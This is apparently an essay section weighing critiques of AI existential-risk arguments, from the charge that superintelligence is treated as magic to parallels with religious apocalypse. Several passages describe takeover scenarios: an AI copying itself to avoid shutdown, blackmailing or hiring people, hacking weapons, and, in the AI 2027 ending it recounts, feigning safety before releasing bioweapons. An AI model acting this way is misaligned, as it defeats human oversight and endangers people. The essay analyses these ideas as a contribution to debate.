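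They find several versions. The psychologist Steven Pinker's is the shortest. The way to deal with an all-powerful, malevolent, tamperproof computer, he wrote, is "don't build one". Blake Richards and co-authors argued in 2023 that a superintelligence would need people to supply its energy and chips, and would therefore want to preserve us, much as we have reason to preserve the plants that make our oxygen. It could do without us only in a fully automated economy, and people would pass many milestones on the way there at which they could reconsider. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, asked in 2016 whether humans wouldn't notice an AI trying to wipe them out and turn the computers off. (By 2023 Schmidt was calling AI an existential risk himself, mainly because of what malicious people might do with it.)

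In the reconstruction by Swoboda and colleagues, the checkpoints are decisions about whether to build the system, give up control of the resources it needs, automate the whole economy, grant it access to weapons of mass destruction, and shut it down if it becomes dangerous. If people can intervene at each checkpoint, they can prevent the catastrophe.

Swoboda and colleagues think only the decision whether to build a superintelligence offers much hope. They argue that optimists about what happens after that forget how capable they have assumed the system to be. A superintelligence could make money on financial markets, persuade people to help it, and hack into weapons systems it had not been given access to. It would foresee an attempt to switch it off and would copy itself elsewhere first.

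Even the decision not to build is harder than Pinker makes it sound. Developers would have to recognise that they were about to create something dangerous, and AI systems have surprised their makers before. Everyone else would have to hold back too. Swoboda and colleagues point out that no lab joined the pause that the Future of Life Institute called for in 2023. They reason that if companies wouldn't pause when there was still relatively little money in generative AI, we shouldn't expect them to act responsibly when the stakes are highest.

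The events of 2026 weaken that inference, because two of the leading companies slowed down even though the stakes had risen a great deal by then. However, this checkpoint requires a prohibition that binds everybody, and the companies fell well short of that by taking short breaks, each on its own terms.

Gradual disempowerment poses a different problem for the checkpoints argument, which depends on someone asking at each checkpoint whether to go on. In Winner's drift, that question never comes up. A firm automates its accounts and a ministry automates its case files, each for good reasons, and such decisions add up to a fully automated economy, though nobody thought they were about superintelligence. People could have intervened at any point, but nothing prompted them to.

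The dispute over sudden takeovers depends on how much a superintelligence could do. If great intelligence gives less power than Swoboda and colleagues assume, Schmidt's question about turning off the computers was a better question than they allow.

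## The charge that superintelligence is imagined as magic

Swoboda and colleagues doubt that people could stop a superintelligence once it existed. A sceptic may ask how they know, since nobody has observed one. Whenever someone points out an obstacle in such a scenario, its proponent can reply that the machine would be clever enough to get round it. Critics who call superintelligence magical mean roughly that "intelligence" has come to stand for whatever ability the scenario requires.

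They have argued it in several ways over the past decade, and some of the arguments are much better than others.

### Cats, emus and a desert island

Maciej Cegłowski, a web developer who writes the blog Idle Words, made a humorous version of this charge in an October 2016 talk in Zagreb attacking Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. The published text, Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), compares Bostrom's machine to a genie that can do anything and takes every wish too literally. It also parodies the intelligence explosion with a story about engineers who build a robot that tells jokes and leave it to improve itself over a weekend. By Monday it is tens of thousands of times funnier than any human, and the engineers and everyone else die laughing.

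The parody is unfair, but it shows how arguments about superintelligence might mislead. "Funnier" at first suggests more of a familiar quality, but by Monday in the parody it means the power to kill, and no one has explained how a joke could do that.

Cegłowski mostly uses examples about animals to argue that intelligence does not guarantee power. Stephen Hawking was far cleverer than a cat, he says, but could not have put an unwilling one in a carrier, and an AI on a server would be in much the same position because it would have no body and could only use words. Einstein could have done it, but with physical strength rather than intelligence. When Australian soldiers used machine guns against emus in the 1930s, the emus scattered and the soldiers gave up.

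MIRI's *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017) answers the talk point by point. It argues that a superintelligence could act without a body because, in a modern economy, "an internet connection is enough". Software already trades shares, and a program with an email account could hire freelancers, rent computers and copy its own code onto them. It could pay someone to catch a cat, and people are easier to influence than cats because a stranger can persuade, employ or blackmail them in writing.

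MIRI adds that repeated contests favour the cleverer side. People once fought rats with clubs and cats, and now they use traps, poison and birth control. Cegłowski's emu example supports this point better than his account suggests. After the soldiers left, the authorities relied on bounties, and hunters claimed more than 57,000 bounties in six months of 1934.

I think it is fair to say the animals lose this exchange.

 

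MIRI's reply shows that a mind without a body can act in the world and that losing the first round doesn't necessarily decide the outcome, but not that a machine would win quickly or unnoticed. A contest over many rounds also gives people time to learn.

Cegłowski's best argument comes from *Gilligan's Island*, an American sitcom about castaways. One of them is a brilliant professor who can make a radio out of coconuts but can't build a boat. Cegłowski says that if Intel's best chip designers were stranded on an island, they would need centuries to make a microchip, because the ability to make one is spread across a civilisation. MIRI thinks this is backwards because software can copy itself. A server farm is more like "an Einstein per blade" (a blade is one thin computer in a rack) than one colossal Einstein, and the other copies could soon have whatever one copy learned. Even if the copies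 were only good engineers, a million of them that never slept and shared everything they learned would be formidable.

Copying an AI would supply the colleagues that the castaways lacked. But the castaways also lacked mines, furnaces and suppliers, and a population of AIs would depend on human industry for those until it had built its own.

### Smarter at what?

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, argues in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017) that minds differ along many dimensions and can't be ranked on a single scale from squirrels through people to machines. A squirrel can remember where it buried thousands of nuts, and a pocket calculator outdoes anyone at arithmetic. Kelly concludes that "smarter than humans" has no clear meaning. He also expects trade-offs, with a mind that is excellent at one thing usually being worse at another. Cegłowski shared his doubt about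 intelligence, writing that "we don't even know if it's a quantity that can be maximized".

Milton Mueller, who studies internet governance at Georgia Tech, argues in *AGI: the illusion that distorts and distracts digital governance* (2025) that three fallacies underlie the fear of AGI: that a machine's abilities could be limitlessly general, that machines have motives like ours, and that a machine that calculates well enough would have unlimited physical power.

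Kelly's argument does little to undermine the usual definition of superintelligence, which does not require a single scale of intelligence. A machine that beats the best lawyers at law, the best chemists at chemistry, and the best humans in every other field is ahead of them even without a common unit. It also does not need unlimited generality, only enough to cover what humans can do. Kelly can still argue that trade-offs will prevent any machine from leading in every field, but that is a prediction about engineering rather than an objection to the definition.

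His argument works much better against comparisons with mice. When Chalmers writes of AI as far beyond us as we are beyond mice, he needs a way to measure the distance. Without one, the comparison conveys how helpless we might feel but not what the machine could do.

Pinker shares Mueller's view of the fallacy about motives. In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, he writes that AI dystopias "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". He argues that despots get their ambition from natural selection in one species of primate, and that intelligence alone is no reason to expect it elsewhere.

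The objection that superintelligent machines are imagined as lusting for power is a good criticism of films, but it doesn't apply to Bostrom, whose instrumental convergence thesis requires no such motive. MIRI gives the example of a machine that chooses between writing poetry and building a paperclip factory by counting the paperclips each plan would produce. It picks the factory without needing pride or ambition.

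Critics can still ask where the machine's lasting goal came from, because intelligence doesn't supply one. Cegłowski says the smartest person he ever met was a roommate who lay around playing *World of Warcraft*. MIRI more or less grants the point. It agrees that people aren't maximisers and that developers might build machines with limited goals, but thinks companies have little financial reason to do so, which is an ordinary argument about incentives, though it may be wrong.

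### Claims that nobody can check

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who ran MIT's AI laboratory, lists "imagining magic" as one of the errors in *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions* (2017). He imagines a time traveller handing Isaac Newton a smartphone. Nothing Newton knew would explain how it lit up, played music and showed moving pictures, and he couldn't guess its limits. He might expect it to run for ever without charging, or to turn lead into gold. Brooks thinks we are in Newton's position with any technology far enough ahead of ours. We don't know its limits, so nobody can show that a claim about it is false, and he regards such claims as matters of faith.

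This version of the charge accurately describes how some people habitually argue. If someone suggests sealing the computer off from the world, they reply that a superintelligence would think of a way out. If someone proposes a safeguard, they reply that the superintelligence would have foreseen it. People who answer every proposal this way are no longer telling us anything about machines.

But someone who doesn't know a technology's limits can also underestimate it. Newton would have been wrong about the gold, and just as wrong to rule out a conversation with somebody on the other side of the world. Brooks therefore gives us a reason to distrust confident reassurance as well as confident predictions of doom.

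In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (2026), the computer scientist Cal Newport makes a similar complaint about today's AI companies. He says nobody has any idea how to create a superintelligent machine, and that the companies avoid this problem by claiming their models will work out how. This is an appeal to recursive self-improvement, the process behind an intelligence explosion, and Newport calls it a "rhetorical crutch".

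Newport is right that "the AI will invent it" can fill a gap in any plan. But people can inspect some parts of AI research, such as writing training code or finding a more efficient algorithm. A forecaster who says which parts AI will speed up, and by how much, makes a claim that others can check.

Alexander Campolo and Kate Crawford examine magical descriptions of AI already in use. In *Enchanted Determinism* (2020), they begin with the sociologist Max Weber, who thought that science and calculation had disenchanted the modern world. Deep learning, the technique behind most current AI, doesn't fit this picture neatly, because it consists entirely of calculation but its developers can't fully explain why it works. Campolo and Crawford found that experts and observers respond by describing the systems as magical while also treating their results as superhumanly accurate. They call this combination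 *enchanted determinism*. Their cases include game-playing programs and an attempt to infer people's sexual orientation from photographs of their faces.

Some critics who make this charge worry mainly about accountability. They argue that describing a system as beyond anyone's understanding makes it hard to hold its makers responsible for what it does, and that describing it as more perceptive than any human leaves people no standing to dispute its decisions about them.

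MIRI's researchers say that nobody understands what goes on inside a trained model, and they are also nearly certain how superintelligence would turn out. These beliefs are compatible, so holding both doesn't show that they imagine superintelligence as magic. An amateur playing the chess program Stockfish can't say which move will win the game, because anyone who could would play as well as Stockfish, but the amateur can still be sure of losing. So it is unfair to demand that people who fear superintelligence explain exactly how it would beat us.

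Mowshowitz (2026) makes a similar point in *AI #197*, a newsletter written during December's alarm over AI and cryptography, saying that anyone who lists the only things AI will be able to do is "reasoning from a bad premise". A concession in MIRI's 2017 reply illustrates this. MIRI granted that all the computing power in the universe couldn't crack a 2048-bit RSA key, a standard kind of encryption key, by brute force. That is true, but codebreakers look for ways to avoid brute force.

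The chess comparison has a weakness. We are confident that Stockfish will win because it has won an enormous number of games under fixed rules and from an equal start. A grandmaster with an extra queen and plenty of time to think should beat it. Humanity would start with the power stations, the chip factories and the armies, and there are no past conflicts with a superintelligence to consult. Our inability to say how a superintelligence would win makes defeat neither likely nor unlikely.

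### Experiments take time

Kelly uses the word "thinkism" for the belief that only a shortage of thought holds back progress. He argues that no mind could work out how human cells age just by reading the existing papers and reasoning about them. Somebody has to do experiments, and these take time because cells age at their own speed.

If a project spends a tenth of its time on physical tests that nobody can hurry, AI could make the whole project at most ten times faster, even if it did everything else instantly. If the tests take half the time, the project could go at most twice as fast. More generally, if a share *f* of the work can't speed up and AI does the rest *s* times faster, the whole project goes 1 / (*f* + (1 − *f*)/*s*) times faster. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who made the argument in 1967 about computers that divide a job among several processors.

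| Share of the time that nobody can hurry | AI does the rest 10 times faster | 100 times faster | Instantly |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 5.3 times faster overall | 9.2 times | 10 times |
| One half | 1.8 times faster overall | 2.0 times | 2 times |

In the row for one half, going from ten times faster to infinitely fast thinking barely changes when the project finishes, so extra intelligence may help little after a certain point. In *Pinker on Alignment and Intelligence*, the commentator Richard Hanania describes his own argument about AI as one about diminishing returns to intelligence, and Amdahl's law is one way such returns could arise.

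The row for one tenth is less reassuring. The philosopher Dan Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, lists the forecasts that make up what he calls the "superintelligence perspective". One of them is a century of technological progress in a decade, which is a tenfold speed-up. People can therefore take the bottleneck seriously and still expect the world to become unrecognisable.

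The share isn't fixed, either. With better theory, researchers might be able to skip nine experiments out of ten, and they could run many of the others side by side. MIRI calculates that a doctor who sees twenty patients a day, 250 days a year, for twenty years will have had 100,000 visits, about as many as Britain's National Health Service handles in 3.6 hours. A system trained on one year of the service's data would therefore get some fifty thousand years of medical experience. This is a good answer to Cegłowski's claim that an AI would have to grow up slowly among humans, as a child does, but a poor one to Kelly, because even a vast number of old records can't show what an untried drug will do.

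When AI improves AI, most experiments run on computers, so progress has to wait for training runs and new chips rather than for cells to grow. Anyone who forecasts an intelligence explosion should say how much of the work consists of this waiting, and forecasts that leave this out deserve the charge that they treat superintelligence as magic.

However, the bottleneck limits how fast a machine could discover new things, and a machine might do terrible damage with what people already know.

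### Capability and power

Mueller's remaining fallacy, unlimited physical power, is about the distance between knowing how to do something and being able to do it.

"Unlimited" overstates the power that the risk argument requires. An AI would only have to be stronger than whoever tried to stop it, at the moment they tried, just as an army can win a war without being all-powerful. But Mueller is right that a clever plan still has to be carried out, and popular accounts of a takeover often say little about how that would happen.

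The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor develop this point into a general theory in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" doesn't mean minor. They distinguish an AI system's capability from its power, meaning its ability to change its environment. Developers can raise capability in a laboratory, but a system gains power largely through what people connect it to and allow it to do. They think the sensible response is to control that access through limited permissions, monitoring and ways to shut systems down, without first working out how to give a machine perfect goals.

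Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish between inventing a method, building useful products with it, and adopting those products, which is usually the slowest step. Factories took around forty years to get much benefit from electricity because owners had to rearrange their buildings and their workers' jobs around it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect hospitals, courts and power grids to adopt AI at least as slowly, particularly where mistakes can kill people.

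This argument explains well why a brilliant model might change the economy slowly, but it is less convincing about a model that misbehaves. A hospital's purchasing rules can delay its adoption of AI but don't stop an AI from breaking into its computers. A capable model can also gain power through persuasion, fraud or hacking. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that AI probably won't be much better than trained people at persuading others or forecasting events. That may be true, but it is a prediction about the point in dispute. An AI company also doesn't have to wait forty years to use its newest model in its own research.

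Slow adoption may not save us from gradual disempowerment either. The factories did all go electric in the end.

The economics writer Noah Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, has come to doubt that AI safety debates should revolve around a sudden leap to "godlike" AI. If he is right, some of the critics' best arguments address the wrong danger, because the need for experiments and the slowness of institutions impede a sudden leap much more than a danger that builds up over decades.

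### Pinker against Alexander

On 20 September 2026 Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist, blogger and co-author of *AI 2027*, challenged Steven Pinker on X to debate the subject "anywhere, anytime". Pinker (2026) declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, because he considered such debates "a spectator sport, not an epistemic tool". But he stood by his view that most doom scenarios are "preposterous", including the one in which a machine consumes our bodies to make paperclips.

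Pinker also offered four arguments, the first of which is the charge of magic. He said that doom scenarios treat intelligence as "a quantity of power" that one can extrapolate from animals to dull humans, smart humans, AI and finally a superintelligence with "perfect omniscience". He thinks that any intelligent system is a mechanism, good at some problems and bad at others, and that it is limited by "knowledge about the world attainable only by observation and experimentation".

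In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) replied on 6 October that his argument needed nothing so grand. He argues that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and that models will eventually surpass humans. He expects progress to level off at some point, but says nobody has a good argument that it will do so just below human level.

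Alexander also reviewed Pinker's record. In 2022 Pinker doubted that larger models would overcome failures such as being unable to add one trophy to two. GPT-4 could do such addition easily, and an internal OpenAI model has since solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics.

Alexander defended the idea of a scale by citing the *g* factor, psychologists' term for the tendency of people who do well on one kind of mental test to do well on others. Researchers have found similar patterns in rats and primates. Similarly, the AI models that are best at translation also tend to be best at writing sonnets and forecasting political events, often without special training in each.

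The *g* factor is a good reply to Kelly's squirrel. Gains in one ability mostly don't come with losses in another, though they could have. This also makes "more intelligent" a defensible phrase. But the *g* factor is a pattern in test scores and doesn't measure how much power a given amount of intelligence brings. Chimpanzees have long been cleverer than mice without gaining control of anything.

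Alexander's comparison of GPT models therefore addresses only half of Pinker's argument. Someone can agree that GPT-9 will be smarter than GPT-6 and still think it will have to run experiments, as people do. Pinker weakened a good point by adding "perfect omniscience". Alexander's argument requires only a machine that knows more than we do, and such a machine could still be ignorant of a great deal.

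Pinker responded on 23 November with a much longer essay. *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026), a satire in the novelist's voice, gives Pinker one point for calling intelligence a mechanism and not an elixir, and another for dismissing Alexander's probability of doom as "moods with decimal points". The criticism is partly fair, since no calculation produces 25 percent rather than 15, but people who put the chance near zero haven't calculated it either. Robbins also notes that both men think AI is dangerous and that governments should regulate it but not ban it.

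Pinker's (2026) *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* opens with the darker ending of *AI 2027*, which is a convenient test of the charge that superintelligence is imagined as magic. In that ending, a superintelligent AI waits until people believe it is safe. It cures most diseases and ends poverty. Then it spends about three months covering the prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels, and decides that humans are in the way. It releases a dozen biological weapons, which quietly infect almost everyone before a chemical spray triggers them.

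Much of this story needs no magic. People trust the AI because it has been useful to them, and much of its power comes from that trust, much as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. The three months of construction look doubtful, because factories need materials, transport and time, but the story would lose little if construction took ten years. Pinker's point about experiments applies most strongly to the weapons. Nobody, however intelligent, could be sure that a dozen new pathogens would spread unnoticed through nearly the whole human population on the first attempt. An AI that cared about surviving might hesitate for that reason. But if it went ahead and the weapons worked only half as well as in the story, billions of people would still die.

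## Comparisons with religion and apocalyptic myth

The treacherous machine in *AI 2027* resembles a figure in the Book of Revelation. Thelot compares the superintelligence in such warnings to the Antichrist, who misleads humanity and gathers power until Christ returns to defeat him.

Historians and scholars of religion have drawn such parallels for about thirty years. Most of the early work was about people who hoped that machines would save us, but critics now use it against people who fear that machines will kill us. A finding about the first belief may not hold for the second.

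### Hopes of salvation

The historian David Noble, in *The Religion of Technology* (1997), argued that the West's enthusiasm for technology continues a religious tradition about a thousand years old. Its early followers believed the end of the world was near and that learning could help recover what humanity lost in Eden. Noble meant the connection literally, writing that "modern technology and religion have evolved together" (quoted in The Frailest Thing's *Algorithms Who Art in Apps, Hallowed Be Thy Code*). His chapter on AI describes a longing for godlike, bodiless intelligence as a step towards personal immortality, and finds traces of it in figures as different as George Boole and Alan Turing.

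Metanexus' *Review of David F. Noble's "The Religion of Technology"* suggests that Noble may have reversed cause and effect. People wanted better tools anyway, and in Christian Europe they gave Christian reasons for wanting them, partly to avoid suspicion of worldliness or even magic. If so, the religious language is better evidence about the inventors' audience than about their motives.

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, made the most detailed comparison. In *Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci (2008) compared early Jewish and Christian apocalypses with popular science books about robots and AI. He found the same elements in both: alienation from the present world, desire for a heavenly new one, and the transformation of human beings so that they can live there. Geraci (2010) names the main texts in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*. The ancient ones include 4 Ezra, the letters of Paul and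 Revelation, and the modern ones are by Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec.

The table lists the parallels he draws. The last column adds the five-step argument about AGI risk, which his comparison does not include.

| Feature | Jewish and Christian apocalypses | Moravec and Kurzweil | AGI risk argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dualism | Good against evil | Mind against body, machine against biology | Absent |
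| Alienation | Good people suffer under evil powers | Bodies make minds slow, forgetful and mortal | Absent |
| A new world, coming soon | God's kingdom, free of evil | Cyberspace, home to intelligent machines | A world without people, or without people in charge |
| New bodies | The saved receive glorified, angelic bodies | People upload their minds into machines | Absent |
| Guarantee | God has ordained it | Evolution and technical progress lead there | Depends on whether people build the machine |

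Geraci's findings fit Moravec and Kurzweil very well and MIRI rather badly. Moravec wasn't worried, because he predicted that "antisocial software would sell poorly" and that companies would soon stop making it.

The two groups share some history. Both expect machine intelligence to quickly surpass ours, and MIRI was once called the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Some people who now fear AI started out as transhumanists, who want to overcome human limits with technology. Transhumanism is the T in TESCREAL, Gebru and Torres's acronym for the movements they see behind the pursuit of AGI. So a critic can reasonably ask how much of the transhumanist hope remains in the fear of AI, but Geraci's comparison doesn't show how much.

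Geraci uses Japan to show that religious background affects how people think about machines. In Shinto, spiritual power is present in rocks, trees and manufactured objects as well as in people. When Japanese factories first introduced industrial robots, Shinto priests often performed rituals to welcome them, and the roboticist Masahiro Mori wrote that robots have the Buddha-nature. Nobody in these examples wants to escape the body or expects history to end. Japan and the United States differ in many other ways, so the contrast is suggestive at best.

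Syed Mustafa Ali argues in *“White Crisis” and/as “Existential Risk”* that Geraci's work leaves out race and colonialism. Geraci and Robinson call this criticism a "powerful remonstrance" in *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism* (2019).

### Fears of doom

Thelot does write about fear. The essay describes six stages that most prophecies of catastrophe pass through, and fits AI to each:

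1. The world is in a bad state. (Human bodies and minds are flawed.)
2. A prophet announces a great change. (AI will free us from our mortal bodies.)
3. A time of trials follows. (People lose their jobs and society is upended.)
4. Humanity's survival is at stake. (A misaligned superintelligence could destroy us.)
5. A higher power intervenes. (A brilliant researcher solves the alignment problem.)
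6. Paradise arrives. (We live in abundance, perhaps as digital minds.)

Thelot gets this apparently close match by combining two opposing groups' beliefs into a story that neither group tells. The stages about escaping our bodies come from optimists such as Kurzweil, and the stage about extinction comes from Bostrom and Yudkowsky. Thelot concludes that the cataclysm in both narratives is "not only inevitable but necessary for the arrival of paradise". But people who warn of extinction think it would rule out paradise, and the optimists hope to reach paradise without a cataclysm.

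A better parallel is the choice between heaven and hell. *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* (Lindsay, 2025) points to the two endings of *AI 2027*. In one, the world becomes "unimaginably amazing in almost every way", and in the other humanity dies out. A reader could conclude that no future between these extremes is possible.

Thomas Moynihan, who has written a history of the idea of human extinction, explains in his Noema essay *Untangling Religion From Our AI Debates* how extinction differs from apocalypse. An apocalypse completes the moral order of the universe by rewarding the good and punishing the wicked. After an extinction, the universe continues with nobody left to care about morality. Nobody at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) looks forward to extinction the way an early Christian could look forward to the end of the world.

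Moynihan nevertheless finds religious parallels in thinking about AI safety. Late medieval theologians worried about what a God with no limits could do, and some Islamic and Christian thinkers, including William of Ockham, pictured divinity as sheer power that nobody could predict or govern. Theologians then distinguished how God has chosen to act from everything God could possibly do, which Moynihan compares to the difference between an aligned superintelligence and an unaligned one. This parallel fits the fear of AI much better than Geraci's does, since it concerns a mind whose powers have no stated limit. Critics who call superintelligence magical also have this lack of limits in mind.

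The anthropologist Beth Singler studied hope and fear together. She attended a two-day transhumanist conference at a British university and followed discussions on LessWrong, the online forum that Yudkowsky founded. According to Geraci and Robinson's summary, she argues that both the hope and the fear stem from anxiety.

The hope came from the conference, where one speaker urged the audience to use technology to phase out suffering. When Singler suggested that the organisers' search for the ultimate ground of goodness sounded like talk about God, they strongly denied it.

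Her example of despair is Roko's Basilisk. In 2010 a LessWrong member argued that a future superintelligence devoted to human welfare might punish everyone who had known it was possible and hadn't helped to build it. Yudkowsky banned the topic and wrote that the post had caused "actual psychological damage" to some readers. Some forum members compared the idea to Pascal's wager, and others to what they had heard in Sunday school.

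The reaction to Roko's Basilisk is good evidence that a community of mostly non-religious people could frighten itself with an idea very like hell. It is weaker evidence about fear of AI in general, because the Basilisk was a notorious oddity even on LessWrong and plays no part in the argument about AGI risk.

### The thinking machine and the conspiracy theory

Natale and Ballatore studied the belief that a machine could think at all. They went through articles from *Scientific American* and *New Scientist* between 1950 and 1975, and closely read about a hundred from each.

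They found that writers constantly borrowed words from other fields. In 1971, for example, *New Scientist* ran the headline "Japanese Robot Has Real Feeling" above an article about a robot with a sense of touch. Writers also treated present failures as future successes. One suggested in 1960 that AI might help cure cancer, reasoning that cancer was an error in a feedback system. There were sceptics throughout the period. The physicist Louis Ridenour calculated in 1951 that a machine as complex as the brain would need a skyscraper to house it and Niagara Falls to power and cool it.

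Natale and Ballatore think sceptics helped keep the AI myth alive, because a continuing argument attracts attention. Today's critics might be doing the same, since an essay that calls AGI a false religion also gives people another reason to talk about AGI.

Natale and Ballatore use "myth" in the scholarly sense and don't judge whether the myth of the thinking machine is true. They follow the *principle of symmetry* from the sociology of science, which requires researchers to explain true and false beliefs by the same kinds of causes. A historian who follows it would explain the spread of a belief in thinking machines the same way whether or not the belief was correct.

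The magazines' record on chess shows why this restraint is sensible. After a conference in 1973, *New Scientist* admitted that a computer able to beat an international master was still a long way off. That was correct, but in 1996 IBM's Deep Blue won a game against Garry Kasparov, the world champion. Singler and Watts (2024), in *The Eschatological Future of Artificial Intelligence*, call AI a "millenarian project" because its ultimate goal, a machine equal to human intelligence, always seems to lie in the future, but people said much the same about chess until computers won.

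Will Douglas Heaven's 2025 article for *MIT Technology Review* compares belief in AGI to a conspiracy theory, whether the believers long for AGI or dread it. In his account, both groups think they have grasped a truth that others can't see, and their beliefs are flexible enough to survive disappointment because they postpone AGI's predicted arrival whenever a date passes.

In other ways the comparison with conspiracy theories is strained. A conspiracy theory normally involves a secret plot, whereas OpenAI publishes its plan to build AGI in its charter. The complaint that predicted dates for AGI keep moving is much stronger, because anyone can check it. A forecaster who keeps postponing AGI without becoming less confident is behaving like a conspiracy theorist, unlike one who says in advance what result would change their mind and then does change it.

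### Does a religious origin make a belief false?

The *genetic fallacy* is rejecting a belief because of where it came from. Georges Lemaître, who proposed that the universe began in a tiny, dense state, was a Catholic priest. The astronomer Fred Hoyle, who gave the Big Bang its name, disliked the theory partly because it reminded him of Genesis. The theory did resemble Genesis, but astronomers settled the question in its favor in the 1960s, when they detected radiation left over from the hot early universe.

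Philosophers have had this argument about the broader idea of progress. In 1949 Karl Löwith claimed that the modern belief in progress is only a secular form of the Christian hope of salvation, and is therefore illegitimate. Moynihan calls this method "genealogical undermining" and prefers Hans Blumenberg's 1964 reply. Blumenberg thought that Christianity had left people with questions, such as where history is heading, after its own answers failed. He considered progress a reasonable idea that went wrong when people stretched it to answer those questions.

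Moynihan thinks the same may be happening with existential risk. He thinks the danger could be real and that people raised among Christian ideas could still be tempted to exaggerate what it means. He particularly distrusts the hope that an aligned AGI would bring history to a perfect and permanent final state. Religious echoes are therefore a reason to check an argument more carefully, but he says explicitly that they don't show the risk is imaginary.

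Some real dangers attract the same comparison. Noble's book has a chapter called "Armageddon: Atomic Weapons", along with chapters on space exploration and genetic engineering. All of these technologies work. If religious hopes and fears surrounded the hydrogen bomb, which can destroy a city, then such hopes and fears around AI can't show that AI is harmless.

Climate science draws similar comparisons. Moynihan notes that opponents of the climate movement call its scientists fanatics. Lindsay reports that the investor Peter Thiel went further, naming both Yudkowsky and the climate activist Greta Thunberg as candidates for the Antichrist.

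A critic of AGI talk may answer that climate scientists have earned their credibility. Measurements have largely matched the projections they have published for decades, whereas nobody has observed a superintelligence. This is a serious and fair point, but it compares the evidence for the two dangers and no longer relies on the parallel with religion.

Lindsay's essay, for example, compares AGI narratives to religion, but he has separate reasons for putting the chance of AGI by 2027, 2030 or even 2041 at approximately zero. He thinks that AGI narratives rest on a misunderstanding of what human intelligence is, and that computers, in a phrase he borrows from the philosopher John Haugeland, "don't give a damn". Whether those claims are right doesn't depend on the religious comparisons.

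### The record of failed prophecies

A more careful critic can avoid the genetic fallacy by arguing from the track record of apocalyptic predictions rather than their origins. On this argument, people have predicted the end of the world many times and have always been wrong, so we should expect the next prediction to be wrong too.

Thelot cites a Wikipedia list of more than 200 dates on which the world was predicted to end. Geraci and Robinson describe the Panacea Society, founded in 1919 in the English town of Bedford, whose members believed that the Garden of Eden had stood there and that Jesus would soon return. The last member, Ruth Kline, was still waiting for his return when she died in 2012.

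A rule devised by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace can be used to estimate the chance of success after such a record. If all *n* previous attempts failed, the estimated chance that the next one succeeds is 1 / (*n* + 2), which is about half of one percent after 200 failures.

Briggs (2022) made this kind of argument on the Effective Altruism Forum in *The AI messiah*. He thought the claim that a superintelligence will soon arrive and transform the world was similar to religious claims about a coming apocalypse, and just as likely to be wrong. In *Engineering Prophecies*, Geraci also writes that his parallels "call into question the likelihood of transcendent machines", because no apocalyptic vision has yet come true. He grants that Moravec and Kurzweil, unlike ancient prophets, can point to progress in computing that anyone can measure. But he adds that exponential growth can't last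 for ever and that people who extrapolate it tend to ignore economics.

Geraci judged in 2018 that Moravec's vision looked little closer than it had in the 1980s. That was reasonable then, but it now holds for only one of the forecast's two parts. Nobody has uploaded a mind, but machine intelligence, the part that matters to people who fear AI, has since advanced enough to solve problems that defeated the best mathematicians.

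The usual reply to the argument from failed prophecies is that a correct forecast of extinction would leave nobody to count it, so anyone who looks back over past forecasts will find only failures, however good the forecasters were. Philosophers disagree about how much we can learn from our own survival, but a perfect record of failure is less informative for extinction forecasts than it would be for weather forecasts.

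Supporters of this reply tend to miss that it does not apply to most of the predictions on Thelot's list. Those predictions are religious, and if one had come true, both the saved and the damned would have witnessed it. The failures do count against the prophets who made them, but those prophets relied on scripture and visions, so their record is a poor guide to an argument about engineering. Forecasts of extinction from secular causes are a much better comparison, and the reply does apply to them because extinction would leave no witnesses.

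A list of failed predictions of disaster also includes warnings that people heeded, because a warning that works can look like a false alarm afterwards. In the Bible, Jonah announces that Nineveh will fall in forty days, the Ninevites repent, and the city survives. In the 1970s chemists warned that certain gases would damage the ozone layer, and governments later agreed to phase them out.

The comparison also depends on which past cases are chosen. Briggs compares AI to past prophecies of the end of the world, but someone else could compare it to past encounters between a society and a technologically stronger newcomer, such as the Spanish conquest of the Aztecs. A commenter on *The AI messiah* objects to relying on any such comparison instead of examining the argument itself. The commenter argues that if we always deferred to whether people with similar-looking beliefs had been right or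 wrong, we would think Christianity 31.1 percent likely to be true and Islam 24.9 percent, because of how many followers each has.

### How much should the resemblance count?

The resemblance to religion could still be weak evidence, and Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability, shows how weak.

Suppose someone gives a warning a 10 percent chance of being true before noticing anything religious about it. Suppose also that 90 percent of false alarms and 60 percent of true warnings resemble religious prophecy. These figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured the rates.

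Out of 1,000 such warnings, 100 are true, and 60 of those look religious. The other 900 are false, and 810 of those look religious. That makes 870 religious-looking warnings, of which 60 are true:

(0.10 × 0.60) / (0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.90) = 0.06 / 0.87 ≈ 0.069

The probability falls from 10 percent to about 7 percent. A government that would act on a 10 percent chance of extinction would surely act on 7 percent too.

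The result depends on how often *true* warnings look religious. The table keeps the other two figures fixed.

| Share of true warnings that resemble religion | Probability after noticing the resemblance |
|---|---|
| 90% | 10% |
| 60% | 7% |
| 30% | 4% |
| 8% | 1% |

To justify all but dismissing AI warnings because they resemble religious ones, a critic would have to show that true warnings of catastrophe hardly ever do. That seems unlikely, because any serious warning involves a danger, someone who announces it, a demand that people change their ways and some hope of rescue. Thelot's six stages are broad enough to fit a great many true warnings, and the more of them they fit, the less we learn when they fit AI.

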